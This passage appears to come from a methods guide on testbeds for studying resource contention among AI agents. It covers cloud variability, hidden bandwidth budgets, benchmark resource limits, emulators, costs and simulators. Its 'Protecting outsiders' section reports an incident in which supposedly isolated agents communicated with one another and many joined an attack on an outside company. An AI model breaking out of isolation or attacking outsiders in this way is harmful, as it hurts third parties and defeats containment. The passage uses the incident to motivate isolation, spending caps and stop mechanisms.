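| Model sampling | Groups in identical conditions behave differently | Repeat the runs |
| Silent service changes | This week's runs differ from last week's | Mix the arms in time and keep dated baselines |

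Cloud performance can vary widely. In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments* (2017), Abedi and Brecht analyzed a month of hourly measurements that another group had made on Amazon's cloud in 2010. Processor scores on large virtual machines with identical configurations ranged from 116,243 to 558,446. Newer clouds vary too. In *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2020), Uta, Custura and colleagues measured a private research cloud for a week and found that bandwidth ranged from 7.7 to 10.4 gigabits a second.

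Caching makes the order of runs matter. Cached tokens don't count toward Anthropic's input token limit, so a second run that opens with the same prompt as the first can send more text before reaching the limit, as long as the cached copy still exists.

### A hidden limit that looks like contention

Suppose ten agents on one rented machine are downloading data, sharing 10 gigabits a second. After ten minutes, the speed drops to 1 gigabit a second and delays grow a hundredfold. The experimenter sees in the log that ten agents were downloading at once and concludes that they overloaded the link.

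Uta and colleagues observed this drop on a common type of Amazon machine, c5.xlarge, when they sent data continuously from one machine to another. Amazon limited the bandwidth with a token bucket whose contents customers can't see. A full bucket allowed about ten minutes at 10 gigabits a second, after which the machine got only 1 gigabit a second. The bucket refilled at about 1 gigabit a second. Ten minutes at full speed therefore used up roughly 5,400 gigabits of credit, which would take an hour and a half to replace, although Uta and colleagues say a complete refill takes several minutes.

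The ten agents in the example share a scarce download budget for the next hour or so, rather than capacity on the link at that moment. Taking turns would not have helped, because the same downloads made one after another at full speed would also have used up the budget. To check whether the number of agents caused the slowdown, the experimenter can have one scripted client download the same total amount from a fresh machine. If the speed drops at the same point, the number of agents wasn't the cause.

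A hidden budget also lets earlier runs affect later ones that should be independent. Uta and colleagues repeated a set of database queries on an emulated version of Amazon's network, lowering the starting budget as they went, as if earlier runs had used it up. More repetitions narrowed the confidence interval, as expected, for a query that hardly used the network, but widened it for one that depended on the network. About 80% of the queries behaved like the second one. Adding back-to-back runs to reduce noise can therefore make an estimate worse.

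In another test, one machine in a cluster emptied its bucket while the others did not. It kept switching between fast and slow, which delayed the whole job. In a testbed with one agent per machine, it would look as if the other agents had crowded out the agent on that machine.

Anthropic's ramp limit, which depends on an organization's recent use, could mislead experimenters in the opposite direction. The first run after a quiet weekend would have a lower limit than the second, and the experimenter might attribute the second run's better results to a change of prompt.

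Providers can also change a machine's network limits. Until August 2019, every c5.xlarge machine that Uta and colleagues rented could send 10 gigabits a second. After that, some could send only 5, and the researchers never learned why. They recommend measuring the network's basic speed, delay and any token bucket before each experiment, and publishing those figures with the results. They also advise starting each run on fresh machines or, where that costs too much, pausing between runs.

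### Headroom and benchmark scores

Resource limits can change agents' scores even when the agents don't share a machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system treated the recommended memory for each task as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a container. The leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

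Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, extra resources prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a correct solution. Above 3x, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages. In a task that involved fitting a statistical model, some language models began by installing a full set of data-science tools. Under a tight limit, the installation ran out of memory before the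 agent had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API was slower at busy times, but did not measure this.

Ordinary benchmarks can provide enough headroom that resource limits stop affecting the score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did this for processor, memory and time, and gave every task eight hours. A testbed for contention has to keep the resource it studies scarce, because agents with ample memory don't compete for memory, but it can provide headroom for everything else. In a study of API quotas, for example, each container should have memory to spare, so that a process killed for lack of memory isn't mistaken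 for an agent's reaction to the quota.

The Anthropic results suggest a different difficulty when memory is the shared resource. Agents that install large packages by default will create more contention than agents that write their own code, even if both groups are equally willing to share.

### Building an emulated resource

An emulated resource is a compromise that keeps the contention and removes most of the outside noise. A typical setup has five parts:

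- a private endpoint, which is a copy of the service that only the testbed can reach
- fixed processor and memory limits, with the guaranteed amount and the maximum set separately
- shaped bandwidth, where software delays or drops packets to imitate a slower link
- replayed background load, made up of scripted requests that stand in for other customers
- interleaved arms, with runs of each arm close together in time

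Running the model on private hardware as well would remove variation in its speed, but most experimenters could do that only with open-weight models.

Uta and colleagues used tc, a standard Linux tool, to imitate Amazon's token-bucket limit on bandwidth on 12 machines in a private cluster. Varying only how full the bucket was at the start changed the running time of the most network-intensive programs by 25% to 50%. On Amazon's own machines, they could not easily have separated this effect from variation in processors and disks.

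The evidence for interleaving comes from comparing a benchmark with itself. Abedi and Brecht took the month of cloud measurements and labeled 20 consecutive trials A and the next 20 B, although all of them ran the same benchmark on the same kind of machine. They then checked whether the 95% confidence intervals for A and B overlapped. If the trials were independent, fewer than 1% of comparisons should show no overlap. In 12 of the 14 series of measurements, 4% to 15% of comparisons showed none, and in the worst case one group appeared 37.8% better than the other.

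Strict alternation (A, B, A, B) mostly solved the problem, but in one series performance rose and fell in a regular pattern that happened to slow the odd-numbered trials, so A and B still seemed to differ. Randomizing the order within each pair removed the false differences. Randomization spreads changes in the environment evenly across A and B but doesn't reduce them, so a small real difference can still be impossible to detect.

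### How close Pantheon came

An experimenter can measure whether an emulator resembles the live resource. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this for internet connections in *Pantheon*, which repeatedly tested about a dozen congestion-control algorithms, including BBR and CUBIC, on real network paths between several countries. For six of those paths, they built emulators with only five adjustable features: the speed of the slowest link, the delay, the queue length, the random packet loss rate, and whether packets arrived at regular or random intervals.

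A search program adjusted these settings until the algorithms performed on the emulator much as they had on the real path. This took about two hours on 30 machines for each path. The resulting emulators matched the algorithms' average throughput and 95th-percentile delay to within 17% on average. The error was lowest, at 12.7%, on a wired path from California to Mexico and highest, at 25.1%, on a cellular path from Mexico to California. When the researchers left one algorithm out of the calibration, the emulator still predicted its performance to within about 20%.

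Some settings mattered more than others. On a path to China, an emulator that copied only the link speed was off by 212%. Adding the delay reduced the error to 190%, then adding the queue length reduced it to 32%, and adding packet loss to 18%. An API emulator with the right requests per minute but the wrong queue could be similarly misleading.

An error of 17% is modest compared with how much the real network changed. When Yan and colleagues measured one path again after two days, most algorithms had become slower and had longer delays. The throughput of one algorithm, Vegas, had fallen by 23% and its delay by more than half. But 17% of 60 requests a minute is about 10 requests, so an emulator with that error could not show that text and live versions agree to within 6 requests a minute, the example margin used earlier.

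An experimenter could calibrate an emulated API by running scripts with different retry rules on the live service and adjusting the emulator until the scripts get the same results on both. Leaving each script out of the calibration in turn, then running it on the emulator, would test whether the emulator works for unfamiliar behavior. Language-model agents may still do something that none of the scripts did, such as starting a program that sends 30 requests a second.

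### Why replaying a recording can fail

Background load is harder to copy than a speed limit. Suppose an experimenter records a live service's response times while ten agents together send 90 requests a minute, and the typical delay is eight seconds. The emulator then imposes the same delays on a new group that holds back and sends only 50 requests a minute. These agents still typically wait eight seconds, even though their restraint would have shortened the queue on the live service, so restraint seems pointless. The replay also fails the test for real contention, because each agent's delay doesn't depend on what the others do.

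Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, use the term "exogenous trace" assumption for the faulty premise that the experimenter's changes would not have affected the recording. They studied video streaming, where an algorithm picks the picture quality of each short piece of video. Researchers often test new algorithms on recorded download speeds. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so a recording made while an algorithm was requesting small pieces shows lower speeds than larger pieces would have reached on the same connection.

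This bias can reverse a conclusion. Alomar and colleagues improved an algorithm called BOLA1 and compared it with another, BBA. A conventional simulator that replayed recorded speeds predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as often as BBA. With real viewers, it stalled 0.7 times as often.

CausalSim corrects for the bias with data from a trial that assigned viewers to algorithms at random. Underlying network conditions should therefore have been similar for every algorithm, so any systematic difference in the recorded speeds must come from the algorithms. The program uses this to infer the conditions behind each recording and estimate the speed a different algorithm would have got. Its predictions of stalling were off by at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the conventional simulator. The equivalent for an API would be to run scripts at several randomly chosen request rates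 and learn how the delay depends on the load.

A simpler solution is to record other customers' requests instead of the delays. The emulator sends these requests to a working server, where they queue with the agents' own. This still assumes that the other customers would have sent the same requests whatever the agents did. But people give up on a slow service, and programs resend requests that a busy service refuses. A recording made during congestion may therefore contain retries that would not have occurred at a quieter time.

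### Protecting outsiders

Agents that overload a live service may delay other customers, who never agreed to take part, whereas overloading an emulated server affects only the experiment. Before the first run on a live service, the experimenter should therefore get the operator's consent and agree with them on a maximum request rate and on someone who can stop the experiment at any time. Paying for an account does not give the experimenter permission to test how the service behaves when overloaded. An operator may insist that the runs take place at night, which protects customers but removes much of the outside traffic that was the reason for using a live service.

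Experimenters also can't assume that agents will stay isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on an outside company. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI responded with plans to restrict internet access, create more isolated test environments, monitor agents' reasoning more closely and tighten its incident response.

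A contention testbed rarely needs general internet access. Its network can block every connection except those to the services under study, and the experimenter can test the block beforehand by attempting connections that should fail.

A hard spending cap limits the damage from runaway agents if neither the agents nor the scaffold can raise it. The cap should be well above the expected cost of a run, because a cap that agents reach becomes a second scarce resource and affects the results. The testbed also needs its own organization account with the model provider. Otherwise, a burst of agent requests could use up the rate limits that colleagues need for other work.

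Each run needs a separate program to enforce stop conditions, such as a maximum duration, a maximum number of requests and, on a live service, a maximum delay for other users. That program should shut down the whole virtual machine, because stopping only the model would leave the agent's background programs running.

### What two arms cost

Model calls usually cost far more than machines. Uta and colleagues spent $171 on three weeks of measurements with c5.xlarge machines.

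An experiment needs two arms of 42 runs each to distinguish a collapse rate of 30% from one of 60%. If each run has ten agents and each agent makes 200 model calls, the experiment requires 2 × 42 × 10 × 200 = 168,000 calls, or 840 million tokens at 5,000 tokens a call.

The price depends on how many of those tokens the model reads and how many it writes. If each call has 4,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, the experiment uses 756 million input tokens and 84 million output tokens. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*.

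| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $9,408 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $4,704 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2,352 |

Detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 30% to 45%, takes 163 runs per arm, which would bring the cost with Fable 5.2 to about $36,500.

An average of 5,000 tokens a call is also low for agents that resend their history at every step. If the history starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 with each call, the average input over 200 calls is about 52,000 tokens. The experiment would then use 8.8 billion tokens and cost about $73,000 with Fable 5.2. Agent benchmarks can use this many tokens. According to Terminal-Bench, one leaderboard run of version 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5.

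Caching removes most of the extra cost. Cached tokens cost $0.20 per million with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price. If each call reads all the earlier history from the cache, the total falls from $73,000 to about $5,800, plus a surcharge for writing to the cache. But cached text expires if no call uses it for a while, so congestion that stalls the agents for long enough also makes their next calls more expensive.

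Waiting time can limit an experiment more than money does. Suppose each run makes 2,000 model calls, and each call leads to one request to a shared service that handles 60 a minute. A run then takes at least 33 minutes. Runs that share the service can't overlap without competing with each other, so 84 of them take about 47 hours. Ten minutes between runs for resetting machines and measuring a baseline adds another 14 hours.

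A faster model wouldn't help much. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast, but the service would still answer only 60 requests a minute, so the agents would spend more of their time waiting for it.

### When a coded simulator is the better choice

Replacing the service with a coded simulator doesn't in itself reduce the cost of model calls, because 168,000 calls cost the same whether the results come from a real server or a simulator. Simulation does save time, because the runs share only the model API and dozens can run at once if they stay within its limits.

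A simulator can also reduce the number of runs needed. It can give two arms exactly the same sequence of chance events, so less of the difference between them is due to luck. By the earlier approximation for paired runs, halving the standard deviation of within-pair differences from 10 requests a minute to 5 cuts the number of pairs needed from 32 to 8.

Simulated episodes can also be much shorter, because the program can start with the resource nearly exhausted. With 20 calls per agent instead of 200, and the same 5,000 tokens per call, the experiment's $9,408 budget would pay for 840 runs, enough to test 20 conditions with 42 runs each.

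A simulator is therefore better for questions about what agents know or believe, such as whether they take less when the prompt states the limit or describes the other users as people. It also suits allocators with simple, known rules, and experiments in which agents might do real damage. It is poorly suited to studying how retries, file locks and memory limits interact, because the experimenter would have to know this already to program the simulator.
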